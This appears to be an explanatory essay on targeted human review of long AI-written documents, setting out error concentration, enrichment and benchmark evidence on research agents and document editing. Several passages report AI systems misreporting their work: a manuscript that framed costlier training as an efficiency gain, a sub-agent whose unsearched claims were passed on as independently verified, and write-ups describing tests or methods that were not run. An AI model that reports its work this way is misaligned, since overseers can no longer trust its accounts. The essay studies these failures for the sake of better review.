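# Targeted human review of long AI-generated documents: where errors gather and how to divide a reviewer's attention

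## What targeted review is and what it assumes

In targeted review, the reviewer checks only the passages of a long document where they expect errors. Several guides now recommend it for text written by language models, such as research reports, technical documentation and grant applications. A reviewer with one hour for a sixty-page report cannot trace every statement to its source, so the usual suggestion is to spend the hour on transitions, summaries and exceptions.

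The two main alternatives to targeted review are full reading and random sampling. In full reading, the reviewer reads every passage but does not necessarily check each statement against its source. In random sampling, the reviewer selects statements to check by chance, with known probabilities, and can then use the error rate among them to estimate the rate among the unchecked statements.

Reading everything in full is getting harder because output is growing faster than the number of people available to read it. The clearest measurement comes from software. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. During that period, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling output with AI. Developers there submit their work as pull requests, which are bundles of changes that a colleague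 can review before they enter the shared code. The volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the pool of reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. These figures cover only code at a single company with no limits on its AI budget, and no comparable series seems to exist for prose. For prose output alone, *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, cites an analysis of more than two million preprints in which authors who adopted language models raised their output by 23.7% to 89.3%, depending on field and background.

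### Claims, errors and enrichment

The unit of counting is the claim, meaning one statement that a reviewer can check separately. A sentence may hold three claims or none. Page and word counts are poor substitutes because reading takes less time than checking. In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue this about deep research agents, which are AI systems that search the literature and write a report on their own. They say readers spend their time tracing which source passage supports which sentence.

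An error is a claim that is false or that its cited source does not support, so a true claim with the wrong citation counts as an error. Rasheed and colleagues give the example of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent that planned correct syntheses but attributed the reaction conditions to papers that had used different catalysts or starting materials.

An omission is something the document should say but does not. Omissions are not included in the count of claims, and a reviewer who looks only at the document has nothing to check. To find an omission, a reviewer has to compare the document with the source or know the subject well enough to notice the gap.

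Drift occurs when a document or task moves away from its source or instructions over successive steps. Rasheed and colleagues describe an example from the AI Scientist, a system that runs machine-learning experiments and writes them up. Its task was to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network while maintaining the network's accuracy. The new training schedule raised accuracy but also required more computation, yet the system's manuscript presented the result as improved training efficiency, with accuracy as the main evidence. A reviewer could confirm every accuracy figure in such a manuscript and still miss the problem unless they compared the manuscript with the original instruction.

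Error density is the number of errors in a passage divided by the number of claims in it. Enrichment measures how concentrated errors are in the passages a reviewer chooses. It is those passages' share of all errors divided by their share of all claims, so a value of 1 means no concentration. If a report makes 200 claims, 8 of them wrong, and the reviewer chooses passages with 40 claims and 4 of the errors, enrichment is 50% divided by 20%, or 2.5.

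| | Claims | Errors | Error density | Share of claims | Share of errors | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen passages | 40 | 4 | 10% | 20% | 50% | 2.5 |
| Remaining text | 160 | 4 | 2.5% | 80% | 50% | 0.625 |
| Whole report | 200 | 8 | 4% | 100% | 100% | 1 |

Dividing 50% by 20% gives an enrichment of 2.5. A random sample of 40 claims would contain 1.6 errors on average, against 4 in the chosen passages, so the reviewer's choice was a good one. It also leaves half the errors where nobody is looking. (How to divide the checking in this report between the two parts is a matter for a later section.)

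The 4% is an invented figure, though realistic for some systems. The human-annotated test set in *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for agents that write expert reports, contained 82 supported claims and 5 unsupported ones among 100. Other measurements are much worse. Rasheed and colleagues cite an audit of deep research agents that found citation accuracy of 40% to 80% across systems. Error rates that high limit enrichment. If 30% of all claims in a report are wrong, even passages in which every claim is wrong have an enrichment of only 3.3, and the reviewer would do better to send the report back than to look for its worst parts.

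The last term, the detection rate, is the probability that a reviewer who examines a wrong claim recognises it as wrong. With a detection rate of 75%, the reviewer in the example finds 3 of the 4 errors in the chosen passages, which is 3 of the 8 in the report.

### Who gives the advice, and why it is plausible

AlgeriaTech, a technology news site, comes closest to giving the advice in full. Its undated article on allocating "editorial attention" takes a magazine editor as the model: someone who skims the structure and then slows down for the opening, the data and the transitions between sections. For AI output it adds edge cases, cited statistics and conclusions to the list. Reviewers should spend 80% of their time on three to five such risk points and spot-check the rest, for example by reading every third paragraph. (That would be a random sample only if the reviewer drew the starting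 paragraph by chance.)

Other writers recommend parts of the same approach. Deng writes, "Your eyes belong at the seams," in *Stop Checking Everything AI Produces*, a post on the blog of Grantable, the company he co-founded. The seams are the hand-overs between steps of production, where a research brief becomes a draft and a draft goes to a reviewer. Lojo warns in *AI Document Summaries* that an AI summary may omit an exception that a business decision depends on. ReadMe, in its guidance on reviewing AI-drafted documentation, says that most of a draft is safe to trust and that the problems are in the same few parts almost every time, including edge cases. The programming site Real Python tells reviewers of AI-written code that they cannot read every line and should focus where the risk is highest.

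Advocates of this advice still check the remaining text. AlgeriaTech keeps its spot checks, and Deng keeps a careful word-by-word reading of the final version. MIDAS's guide *Checking AI Output* has a rival rule that researchers should check every specific claim, statistic and citation that the AI introduced or modified, wherever it appears.

People understandably find transitions, summaries and exceptions suspicious. Each depends on material elsewhere in the document or its source, so the model can fail by getting that relation wrong as well as by getting a fact wrong. It can write two sound paragraphs and join them with a "therefore" that neither supports. A summary condenses many claims into a few, and a hurried reader may read nothing else. An exception is often a short clause, and the sentence reads well without it.

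That argument rests on plausibility, and there is little evidence for it. No study seems to have compared all three kinds of passage with the rest of the same documents. AlgeriaTech asserts that language models fail in predictable ways, but its figures cover workloads, developers' trust in AI tools and security flaws in code, not where errors fall in a document. Research on partial checking has mostly not addressed the question either. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026), a study of checking AI-generated texts on a limited budget, tests only uniform random audits and leaves non-uniform inspection to future work. He et al. list how to allocate scarce human attention across AI output as an open question.

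### The five premises

The case for targeted review rests on five premises:

1. Errors are concentrated in certain passages.
2. The reviewer can tell in advance which passages those are.
3. Checking less text makes each check better.
4. The unread part holds few errors, or harmless ones.
5. Directing attention to some passages does not worsen review of the others.

Targeted review assumes that errors are concentrated where the reviewer looks. If they are spread evenly or gather elsewhere, the reviewer finds no more than a random sample of the same size would have found, and loses the estimate that a random sample provides. A perfectly even spread looks unlikely, since errors do cluster in stories and dialogue summaries. In *Lost in Stories* (2026), a study of long stories by language models, the facts that the models later contradicted appear mostly 15–30% of the way into the story, while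 the contradictions extend toward its later sections. In the errors that human annotators marked for *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), distorted viewpoints tended to come at the beginning of a dialogue summary, misattributed speakers largely in the middle, and material from outside the conversation mostly at the end. We can't infer much from either study about errors at transitions or exceptions in a report.

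Even when errors are highly concentrated, a reviewer benefits only if the pattern is visible before the errors are found. In the dialogue summaries, a reviewer could use those positions only by knowing which type of error to expect. Kostakos (2026) observes in *Ignore the Writing* that academic peer reviewers used to treat clear prose as a sign of clear thinking. AI can now produce competent prose on demand, so reviewers can no longer rely on clumsy paragraphs to show where the writer was out of their depth. That leaves experience with the same kind of document. AlgeriaTech sensibly advises logging every error and its location for four to six weeks, then using the log to decide where to look. The log may not apply to other kinds of document. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) proposes a method for deciding which aspects of a case a human should judge when an AI has scored all of them. On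 data from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, the method settled on one fixed subset of ten broad aspects, but the paper treats that result as specific to this domain and level of detail.

The premise about better checks depends on reviewers missing errors because they are tired. According to Real Python, most people start to lose focus at about four hundred lines of code or an hour of work. Deng noticed that after approving dozens of requests from a coding agent without finding anything wrong, he was barely reading before he clicked accept. A shorter reading list should raise the detection rate if fatigue is what limits it, but changes little if the reviewer lacks expertise or cannot open a source. Also, one claim in a summary may rest on a dozen others, so 40 claims from the summaries could take longer to trace than 40 from the body.

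The improvement also has to be large. In the 200-claim report, the chosen passages contain 40 claims and half the errors, so a reviewer who reads only those passages needs twice the detection rate of a full reader to find as many errors. If the full reader catches 40% of all errors, the targeted reviewer must catch 80% of those in the chosen passages. If the full reader catches more than half, the targeted reviewer will find fewer errors even by catching every one in those 40 claims.

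Targeted review works if the errors in the unread part are either few or harmless. In the example they are not few, because the unread text has a quarter of the error density of the chosen passages but is four times as long, so it contains just as many errors. Whether they are harmless depends on what they are about, and one wrong dosage or contract date matters more than a page of small slips. In *The Deep Research problem*, Evans says he cannot trust a table that contains mistakes, however few. That is too strict for many uses, such as a first survey of an unfamiliar subject, but about right for a figure that somebody will act on.

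Evidence from the software company is somewhat reassuring on this point, since the share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise as human review declined. But automated review expanded over the same months, from about 19% of pull requests to 84%, and He and colleagues caution that measures like the reversal rate miss defects and maintenance problems. A reviewer who reads selectively is also less able to find contradictions. In *Lost in Stories*, geographical contradictions were on average 31% of the story's length away from the facts they contradicted, so someone who reads only one of the two passages sees nothing wrong with it.

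The premise about review elsewhere fails if marking some passages makes reviewers miss more errors in the others. A reviewer may take the absence of a warning as a sign that the text is sound. This is one form of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or the lack of it, instead of checking for oneself. The risk applies when someone reads the whole document with certain parts marked, which is probably how a cautious organisation would introduce targeted review, but not when the reviewer would never have read the unmarked passages. Evidence from current conditions is scarce. *When Should Humans Step In?* calls for a prospective study with real reviewers that also measures automation bias before any consequential use of its method. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which also recommends using monitoring software to direct scarce human attention, acknowledges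 that nearly all of its empirical evidence on oversight predates agents that work through long tasks on their own.

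## Transitions: linking sentences and hand-overs between steps

In advice on reviewing AI text, "transition" can mean a linking sentence, which AlgeriaTech tells reviewers to read closely, or a hand-over between steps, which Deng calls a seam. Linking sentences are visible in the finished document, but a hand-over usually leaves no trace there, so a reviewer can examine it only with the earlier version, the original instruction or a log of the run.

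### False links between true statements

Linking words such as "therefore" and "as a result" add a claim to the ones they join. Suppose a hospital writes in its annual report, "We introduced surgical checklists in 2023. As a result, infections fell by a fifth in 2024." The hospital's records confirm both events, but "as a result" adds the claim that the checklists caused the fall. If infections fell just as much at hospitals without checklists, nothing supports that claim, and the passage contains an error even though every figure and date in it is right.

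Contrasts can be false in the same way. A report might say, "The northern office cut its costs by 6%. By contrast, the southern office kept all its staff." A reader will conclude that the southern office did not cut its costs, or that the northern one dismissed people. If the southern office also saved 6%, by renegotiating its lease, and nobody lost a job in the north, both statements are true but the contrast is false. Other linking words also add claims. "Similarly" means that two things are alike, "for example" means that a case falls under a general statement, and "in other words" means that two sentences have the same meaning. A reviewer can test a linking word by striking it out, asking what the reader would no longer believe, and looking for support for that belief.

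A reviewer who checks a document one factual statement at a time will tend to miss errors in the links between statements. They confirm the first statement in its source, do the same for the second and move on. The link often has no citation, because the model supplied it while writing. Error rates calculated by splitting a text into factual statements and scoring each one also omit these errors, unless the scorers count the links as claims.

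Language models may be especially likely to get links wrong. Rasheed and colleagues point out that research agents usually find sources by similarity of topic. A search for evidence that treatment X reduces symptom Y turns up papers that mention both, whether they found that the treatment works, found that it doesn't, or studied something else. The agent can then have a real paper about the right treatment and symptom but get the relation between them wrong. Rasheed and colleagues base this argument on how retrieval works and do not count how often it produces a false link.

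*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* by Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gives a real example, in which a research agent had to identify a snooker match from a list of conditions. One condition was that the losing player had turned professional after 2010 and before 2017. The agent had settled on the 2021 UK Championship final between Zhao Xintong and Luca Brecel. It noted that Zhao turned professional in 2016 and concluded that the match met the condition. The year is within the range, but Zhao won that final, and the condition was about the loser.

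This error was fairly easy to see. When Wang and colleagues gave AI models the log of the run and asked them to find the errors, most of the models that simply read it through marked this step but missed the earlier mistake that had led to it. That they caught this step is mildly encouraging for anyone who plans to read links closely.

Neither paper gives a rate of false links. Wang and colleagues sort errors into 18 kinds, and the nearest to a false link is "unsupported commitment", which covers any conclusion that the agent adopts without evidence. Without a rate, the enrichment of linking sentences can't be calculated. It could be below 1, because many linking sentences, such as "Turning now to costs", make no claim that could be wrong in any way that matters. These sentences are common at the breaks between sections, where AlgeriaTech's editor slows down. The links that can be false assert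 a cause, a contrast, an inference or a likeness, and they can appear anywhere in a paragraph.

The better reason to check the links between sentences is that it takes little effort; the evidence does not show that errors gather there. A reviewer can reject a bad inference by reading the two statements it joins, without opening a source, though a causal claim usually does need one. So it makes sense to check every "therefore" and "by contrast" in the passages that matter, in addition to checking facts.

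### Editing a document and undoing the edit

Measurements of hand-overs are much better. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) simulates a person giving a language model the same document for one edit after another. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 work environments across 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography, subtitles, recipes and fiction. Each environment contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), five to ten editing tasks, and a larger set of related documents that the tasks do not require.

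Scoring such edits would normally require an expert in each field to write out the correct result. Laban and colleagues avoid this by pairing every edit with its inverse. In one environment, the document is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit. The model is told to split the ledger into separate files by expense category, then to merge those files back into a single ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original. The model carries out each instruction in a new session, with no memory of the previous one, and the two together make one round trip. A full run consists of ten round trips, or 20 interactions, rotating through the available edits.

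The reconstruction score measures how much of the original survives. After *k* interactions it is

RS@*k*(*s*) = sim(*s*, *ŝ*<sub>*k*/2</sub>),

where *s* is the original document, *ŝ*<sub>*k*/2</sub> is the version that comes back after *k*/2 round trips, and sim is a similarity between 0 and 1. A separate program for each field breaks the document into its parts and compares them. For a recipe, the ingredients count for 40% of the score, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%. If 200 g of butter becomes 800 g the score drops sharply, while 0.2 kg in place of 200 g costs nothing.

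Laban and colleagues tested 19 models. The three best lost 25% on average over 20 interactions, and the average loss for all 19 was about 50%.

| | Score after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a round trip that cost at least 10 points | Share of loss from such round trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38.1% | 86.3% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 49.7% | 86.1% |
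| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55.2% | 80.9% |

The 25% is an average fall in score. It does not measure the share of edits that went wrong or the share of statements that ended up false. A trade-press report, IT Brew's *Microsoft says LLMs degrade documents during long workflows*, misrepresents the figure when it describes the best models as corrupting data about a quarter of the time.

A trial of one or two edits would have missed most of this, and would have given an organisation little idea of how a model performs by the twentieth. After a single round trip, the three models still scored 94% or more. Two others, GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5, both scored about 91% at that point but finished at 48.3% and 64.1% respectively.

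The losses also depended heavily on the kind of document. Of the 19 models, 17 could edit Python code without loss, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% or more in only 11 of the 52 fields. In a separate analysis of GPT 5.2, documents closer to ordinary prose suffered more damage than repetitive, structured ones, which suggests that reports are at higher risk.

### A few bad round trips

Most of the damage came from large losses in single round trips. Laban and colleagues call a loss of at least 10 points in one round trip a critical failure, and they attribute about 80% of the total loss to these failures. Their figures for individual models range from 81% to 97%. A model would return the document almost intact in some round trips, then lose 10 to 30 points or more in a single one. Stronger models had critical failures later and in fewer round trips, but the researchers found no sign that these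 models were better at avoiding small errors.

The errors are concentrated, at least over time. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 38% of the runs contained a critical failure, and those runs must account for at least 86% of all the loss. Dividing the second figure by the first, as for enrichment, gives about 2.3. But this calculation selects the bad runs after they have been scored, whereas a reviewer needs to know at the time which edit has gone wrong. The evidence is therefore weakest on the second premise of targeted review, that the pattern is visible in advance.

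The type of edit only weakly predicts how well a model will do. Laban and colleagues labelled each task with the operations it required and compared the scores of GPT 5.2 over 14,973 single round trips. Scores were slightly lower on tasks that involved splitting and merging (correlation −0.080) or sorting items into classes (−0.076), and slightly higher on tasks that involved local work, such as changing strings of text (+0.068) or adding references. A plausible reason is that splitting a document forces the model to keep track of the whole of it, so material can disappear or end up in the wrong place. Each of these correlations accounts for less than 1% of the variation in scores, and Laban and colleagues call the result preliminary because it comes from a single model.

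Tasks that combined many operations did show a larger gap. The average score was 94.0% for tasks with one operation and 82.6% for tasks with five. However, only about 5% of the tasks in the benchmark involve four or more operations.

A document's edit history may be a better guide to its errors than the latest edit. When GPT 5.4 repeated the same pair of edits ten times, it finished at 87.1%, against 66.9% when the edits varied. Each new kind of edit seems to add its own errors. Length makes this worse. In another test with GPT 5.4, 1,000-token documents finished at 91.4% and 10,000-token documents at 59.9%, although they were only about 7 points apart after the first round trip. Scores were still falling after 100 interactions, by which time GPT 5.4 had dropped below 60%. On these figures, a long document that has been through many different edits deserves more suspicion than a short one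 that has been through the same edit many times.

None of this shows which passages contain errors. The score covers the whole document, so a ledger that loses 15 points may be missing an entire category of expense or have small changes to amounts throughout. The score also covers both halves of a round trip, so it can't show whether the edit or its inverse caused the damage. Laban and colleagues have found that errors cluster at certain hand-overs, but their method cannot show whether those errors are near the joins in the text, in the middle of sections or spread evenly across the document.

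The size of the losses also calls for caution. The work is simulated, and nobody looks at the document between edits. A real user would notice if half a ledger vanished and would restore the old version. Laban told IT Brew that the benchmark is a stress test of chained edits and that its figures "do not reflect business outcomes or user satisfaction". The benchmark also uses only precise, reversible edits, which excludes many of the edits people request in a report, such as improving the style or shortening an argument.

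In the main test the models had no tools and wrote out the files themselves, which gives them many chances to change something by accident. When Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code, scores fell by a further 6 points on average. They describe the set-up as unoptimised, and a system that changed only the necessary lines could well do better.

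The models tested date from early 2026 or before. Scores for the OpenAI models rose from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT 5.4, released 16 months later. Scores for newer models are hard to find, but if the trend has continued, a loss of 25% overstates the damage the best current systems do to a document of this size. But other features of the test inflate the scores. The documents are short compared with a sixty-page report, and in about one step in six the model carried out only part of the instruction, which probably makes the edit easier to undo.

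### Error rates at each stage of a research run

Wang and colleagues studied hand-overs inside the work of research agents. They ran each of 465 questions from three public benchmarks with three models from 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) under two agent frameworks, the software that lets a model search and use tools repeatedly. They divided the log of each of the resulting 2,790 runs into spans, which are stretches of work with one local aim, such as checking a source or comparing two candidates. Two language models proposed errors in each log, and human experts checked the proposals against the evidence, corrected them and added errors the models had missed. A benchmark called TELBench uses a selection of 1,000 runs to test whether AI systems can find the errors. The rates by stage come from all 2,790 runs.

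A span counts as an error if it introduces, relies on, amplifies or finalises a mistaken or unsupported judgement that affects the answer. Failed searches, tentative guesses and mistakes the agent later corrected do not count.

Raw counts would be misleading, since agents spend most of their spans searching. Wang and colleagues therefore divide the number of error spans at each stage by the number of all spans at that stage:

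| Stage | What the agent does | Spans with an error | Enrichment, counted in spans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Searches and opens sources | 2.9% | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Decision-making | Compares candidates and commits to one | 60.5% | 3.5 to 9.6 |
| Finalization | Writes the final answer or report | 51.8% | 3.0 to 8.2 |

The last column estimates each stage's enrichment, which is its error rate divided by the overall error rate, using two other figures in the paper. Errors make up 17.4% of the spans in failed runs and 6.3% in successful ones, so the overall rate lies between the two. About half the runs failed, which suggests an overall rate near 12% and an enrichment of about 5 for decision-making.

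That is a high concentration, and in this case a reviewer could know where to look before finding any errors. In the decision-making step, the agent turns the material it has collected into a conclusion. A reviewer with the log and an hour would do far better to read the decisions than the searches. This concentration is also the best support so far for Deng's advice about seams, although his seams are the joins between larger steps.

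One reason to discount the 51.8% for finalization is that error spans include those that only rely on or repeat an earlier error. In the snooker run, four of the eight spans count as errors, and all four belong to the same mistake. The final span is one of them because it carries the wrong match through to the answer. So the figure partly measures how often agents carry an old error through to the end, and it doesn't show how often the last step creates a new one. The same doubt applies to the rate for decision-making.

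The task also differs from writing a long report. These runs answered questions with a single short answer, so an early wrong choice could easily make the final answer wrong. A long report makes many claims that do not depend on each other, so one bad decision may affect only a few paragraphs. The models are also about a year old.

Gaps in the evidence were the most common error, but runs that contained them failed less often than runs with certain rarer errors: skipping a check, searching too narrow a set of candidates, sticking to a first guess or misreading a condition. A reviewer who simply looks for the most common error will spend much of their time on less harmful problems.

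### Early commitments and late symptoms

At least one error span appeared in 97.3% of the runs that ended with a wrong answer and in 36.9% of those that ended with a right answer. A correct final answer is therefore poor evidence that the steps behind it are sound, which matters when the reader relies on the reasoning as well as the answer.

One of those successful runs went wrong at a hand-over between two agents. The task was to find the title of an essay from clues about its author, including that the author had given seven invited talks on the Siege of Leningrad in 2018 and 2019. The main agent passed the search to a second agent, which reported that the historian Alexis Peri matched, with seven talks. But the log contains no searches by the second agent, and several of the talks it listed were not clearly about the siege. The main agent accepted the claim and added statements about Peri's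 education and the essay's acknowledgements as though it had confirmed them separately. The final report repeated all of this as independently verified.

The title was correct, so a reviewer who checked only the answer would have passed the report, including its false statement about verification. Many of the AI checkers found no errors in this run, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the right answer influenced them. A reviewer at the hand-over could have caught the problem by asking what the second agent had looked up.

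The snooker run shows how an early commitment can misdirect later steps. The agent named the 2021 final as a likely match in its first span, before checking it against the full list of conditions. Because of that choice, it gathered the frame scores, looked up Zhao's career and spent three spans on whether the referee had qualified in a December. Much of this research was reasonable, but it was about the wrong match. When the agent did not find the evidence about the referee, it did not consider other matches. It finished with the same candidate and did not give the right total of points.

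A reviewer who starts from the final answer sees a wrong number. The obvious correction is to add up the points again, but that would produce an accurate total for the wrong match. The error to correct is in the first step, which identified the wrong match.

An early commitment can also lead an agent to dismiss evidence against it. In a third case, an agent had to say which fruits in a painting by Janet Fish had also appeared on a ship's breakfast menu. It found an incomplete description of the painting that mentioned watermelon, pears and lemons, and treated this as a full list. It later searched for pears and bananas, which should have prompted it to recheck the list. Instead, it concluded that the painting contained no bananas and that the question was probably about a different painting. The correct answer was pears and bananas.

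Instructions can also get lost between steps. Rasheed and colleagues describe a run of the AI Scientist in which the plan was to test a method at several values of a setting called *k*. Later revisions of the code tested only one value, but the write-up still described the full set. They attribute this to such systems storing requirements as ordinary prompt text, which has less influence as the run gets longer. Adding a reviewing agent may not help, because it often works from the same record as the writer and checks whether the paper is internally consistent. They also cite an analysis of multi-agent systems in which 44.2% of failures came from errors in the specification, a misunderstanding of the task or a poor division of it into parts. Those failures occur in the first hand-over, from the person's request to the plan.

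In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, first errors were most common near the beginning and near the end, so some agents went wrong only when they came to commit or write. A reviewer who read only the opening steps would miss those late errors.

Finding the origin of an error is hard, at least for AI systems. On TELBench, models that only read the log identified the first error span in 10% to 16% of runs. Wang and colleagues' method lists the agent's important claims, records where each one first appears and which later steps rely on it, and then checks whether anything in the log supports it. With the best model, this method found the first error in 24.1% of runs, and in 12% of the 400 harder ones. The paper has no comparable figure for people working under time pressure, but a reviewer can expect tracing a mistake to its source to take a while.

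### What to compare at a hand-over

To check a hand-over, the reviewer needs both the input and the output. Shanti Greene of the AI company AnswerRocket recommends in IT Brew that each agent save its output as a plain text file, so that a person can inspect every stage. He also suggests comparing word counts for documents that should not change. Saving the files is good advice and takes almost no effort, but word counts are less useful than they used to be. Laban and colleagues separated missing content from altered content and found that deletion caused 70% to 73% of the damage by the weakest models, but only 22% to 27% for the Claude 4.6 models. Most of the stronger models' errors would leave the length about the same, as would changing 200 g of butter to 800 g in a recipe.

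For a local edit, a program that highlights every changed line is a better check, because any change outside the requested passage is immediately suspect. It helps much less after a split, merge or reordering, when almost every line will have moved. In those cases the reviewer can count the entries before and after, compare totals, and trace a few items from the old version to the new one. If there is time for only a few such comparisons, it is sensible to start with the edits that reorganised the whole document, though the evidence for preferring them is weak. If the document has been through many edits, comparing the final version with the original may be the best use of the time.

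In a research run, the reviewer should look for the point where the agent settles on an answer and ask which conditions it had checked by then. Rereading the original request alongside the conclusion is also worthwhile. When one agent has reported to another, the reviewer should check whether the log contains the searches described in the report.

All of this requires records that a reader of the finished document may not have. Without them, the evidence on hand-overs is little help in deciding where to look in the text, and it is no reason to read the sentences between sections more closely than the rest.

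## Summaries and conclusions

Reviewers can see summaries in the finished document, unlike hand-overs, and should compare each one with what it summarises. A summary of an outside source, such as a contract or a set of medical trials, has to match that source, while an abstract, executive summary or conclusion has to match the body of the document.

A summary of an outside source should also add nothing to it. *HALoGEN* (2025), a benchmark for hallucinations (false or unsupported statements by language models), counts a summary statement as an error if it goes beyond the given text, even if the statement is true. Among the more useful models in the test, 17% of summary errors were added outside facts, and the other 83% came from mishandling the text. A reviewer who knows the subject may recognise a false addition from memory, but needs the source open to catch a misreading.

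According to *AI-Facilitated Analysis of Abstracts and Conclusions* (2025), scientists generally expect every factual claim in an abstract or conclusion to come from the body of the document and be supported there. A reviewer can check this quickly because both texts are in the same file. But the body may misreport its sources, so a summary can match the body and still be wrong. A reviewer who only has time for this comparison should record that they checked the summary for consistency, not accuracy.

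### Wrong summaries and hidden errors

Suppose the body of a city's report reads, "In the year after four streets got separated cycle lanes, injuries there fell from 50 to 44, which may be due to chance. Two more streets got painted lanes but had too few injuries to compare. Shop takings on all six streets rose by 3%." The summary reads, "The new cycle lanes cut injuries by 12% and boosted local trade."

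The body is correct, but the summary has three errors. It combines the two groups of streets, so a figure for four streets seems to cover six. It presents a fall that may be due to chance as definite. It also uses "cut" and "boosted", which imply that the lanes caused the changes, when the body reports only that the changes came afterwards. A reviewer who searches the body for the 12% will find 50 and 44, calculate the same percentage and approve the sentence.

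A summary can also hide an error in the body. Suppose the body has a table of injuries on the four streets, and someone has typed 4 for one street where the police recorded 14. The table then shows small rises on three streets and a drop from 13 to 4 on the fourth, which a reader would probably question. The summary gives only the total, a fall from 50 to 44, which looks unremarkable and matches the table. With the correct figure, injuries rose from 50 to 54.

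A report can also give correct numbers but misdescribe the work behind them. In *Beyond the Text* (2026), Shen, Wu and colleagues compared reports by AI research agents with the code behind them. Of the 96 projects they could audit, 28 had at least one mismatch between report and code. Running the code reproduced the reported numbers in 33 projects, but in 8 of those the code did not match the report's description of the work. A summary of one of those eight reports could give the right result but attribute it to a method the agent had not used.

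### AI-generated health conclusions

In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), Jung, Diniz and colleagues tested how well AI systems summarise medical evidence, using Cochrane reviews as the standard. Each review collects the studies on one clinical question, appraises their quality and ends with a short conclusion by its expert authors. The researchers turned each review's objective into a question and asked AI systems to answer it with a one-paragraph conclusion. Their collection has more than 9,200 questions, but the main test used 268 reviews published after the models' training data ended, so no model could have memorised the answers.

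The eight systems were GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Perplexity's sonar-reasoning-pro and four deep research agents. Each answered the questions with ordinary web access and again with a filter that blocked Cochrane reviews, because an agent that finds the published conclusion can copy it. Language models then split every answer into single facts and labelled each as supported by the review, contradicted by it or not supported.

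Depending on the system and set-up, 44.8% to 84.0% of the conclusions contained at least one fact that contradicted the review, and 94% to 100% contained at least one that the review did not support. An unsupported fact may still be true, because the review may not mention it. Consumer products also did badly, although they had access to the Cochrane reviews. At least one contradicted fact appeared in 56.3% of answers from Google AI Overview and 50.8% of those from OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians.

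Jung and colleagues read 30 of the conclusions closely and found some of the same faults as in the cycle-lane summary. Gemini 3 Pro called the DASH diet a powerful way to prevent cardiovascular disease and cited "high-quality evidence", but the Cochrane review had found the effect on major cardiovascular outcomes inconclusive, with evidence of low to very low certainty. Other conclusions merged separate outcomes into one broad claim of benefit, or reversed the direction of an effect. One reversal is debatable. An agent wrote that large trials, two of which it named, had found no significant benefit from early surgery for a type of brain haemorrhage. That may be accurate about those trials, but the review concluded that surgery may reduce deaths.

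Most of these failures happened while the agent was writing. The researchers read 20 logs and found failures of synthesis in 18 and failures to find or select the right sources in 6. In some runs the agent had retrieved the Cochrane review and still turned "very uncertain" evidence into a claim that the treatment works. In others it gave precise effect sizes that appear in none of its sources. The sample is small, but it supports checking a summary against its source even when the model clearly had the right one.

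One newer model scored somewhat higher than the original systems. Jung and colleagues use a score that combines correctness and coverage, and the reviews' own conclusions get 0.95. With Cochrane reviews blocked, the best of the original systems scored 0.337. In September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411 on a more recent set of reviews, while six other new models scored between 0.299 and 0.324.

### "At least one error" and error density

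The figure of 84.0% sounds as if most of what the system wrote was wrong, but only 4.3% of its facts contradicted the review. The share of texts with at least one error depends on their length as well as their error density. If each of *n* claims has the same probability *d* of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − *d*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

In a 200-claim report with an error density *d* of 4%, a ten-claim summary has a 34% chance of containing at least one error. For the other 190 claims, the chance is over 99.9% at the same density, because there are more of them.

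The health study has a real example of this in GPT-5.1 and DR Tulu, a small open research agent that writes much shorter conclusions:

| | Facts per conclusion | Contradicted facts | Conclusions with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu, ordinary web access | 21.3 | 4.3% | 47.8% |
| GPT-5.1, ordinary web access | 53.6 | 4.3% | 84.0% |
| DR Tulu, Cochrane blocked | 15.7 | 5.3% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.1, Cochrane blocked | 53.1 | 4.5% | 80.6% |

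With ordinary web access, the two systems had the same density of contradictions, and the gap between 47.8% and 84.0% comes mostly from length. With Cochrane reviews blocked, DR Tulu had the higher density but the lower share of conclusions with a contradiction. Ranking the systems by that share would give the wrong order for accuracy per claim.

The formula predicts 61% and 91% for the first two rows, which is more than the study found, probably because some conclusions contain several contradictions and others none. Hallucinations also tended to occur together in *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), a test of AI tools that answer questions about a set of documents. Only 12 of the 40 answers contained any.

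The judging model's mistakes also add up as conclusions get longer. If it wrongly marked 2% of facts as contradicted, about two-thirds of conclusions with 54 facts would get at least one false mark. On these labels, the model agreed with medical experts about 70% of the time, roughly as often as two experts agreed with each other. The 84.0% is therefore best treated as a rough figure.

Across all the systems and set-ups, 3.6% to 8.4% of facts contradicted the review. These densities cover only the conclusions. The study did not include a longer report with each conclusion, so there is no density for body text to compare them with.

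### Invalid results that stay out of the report

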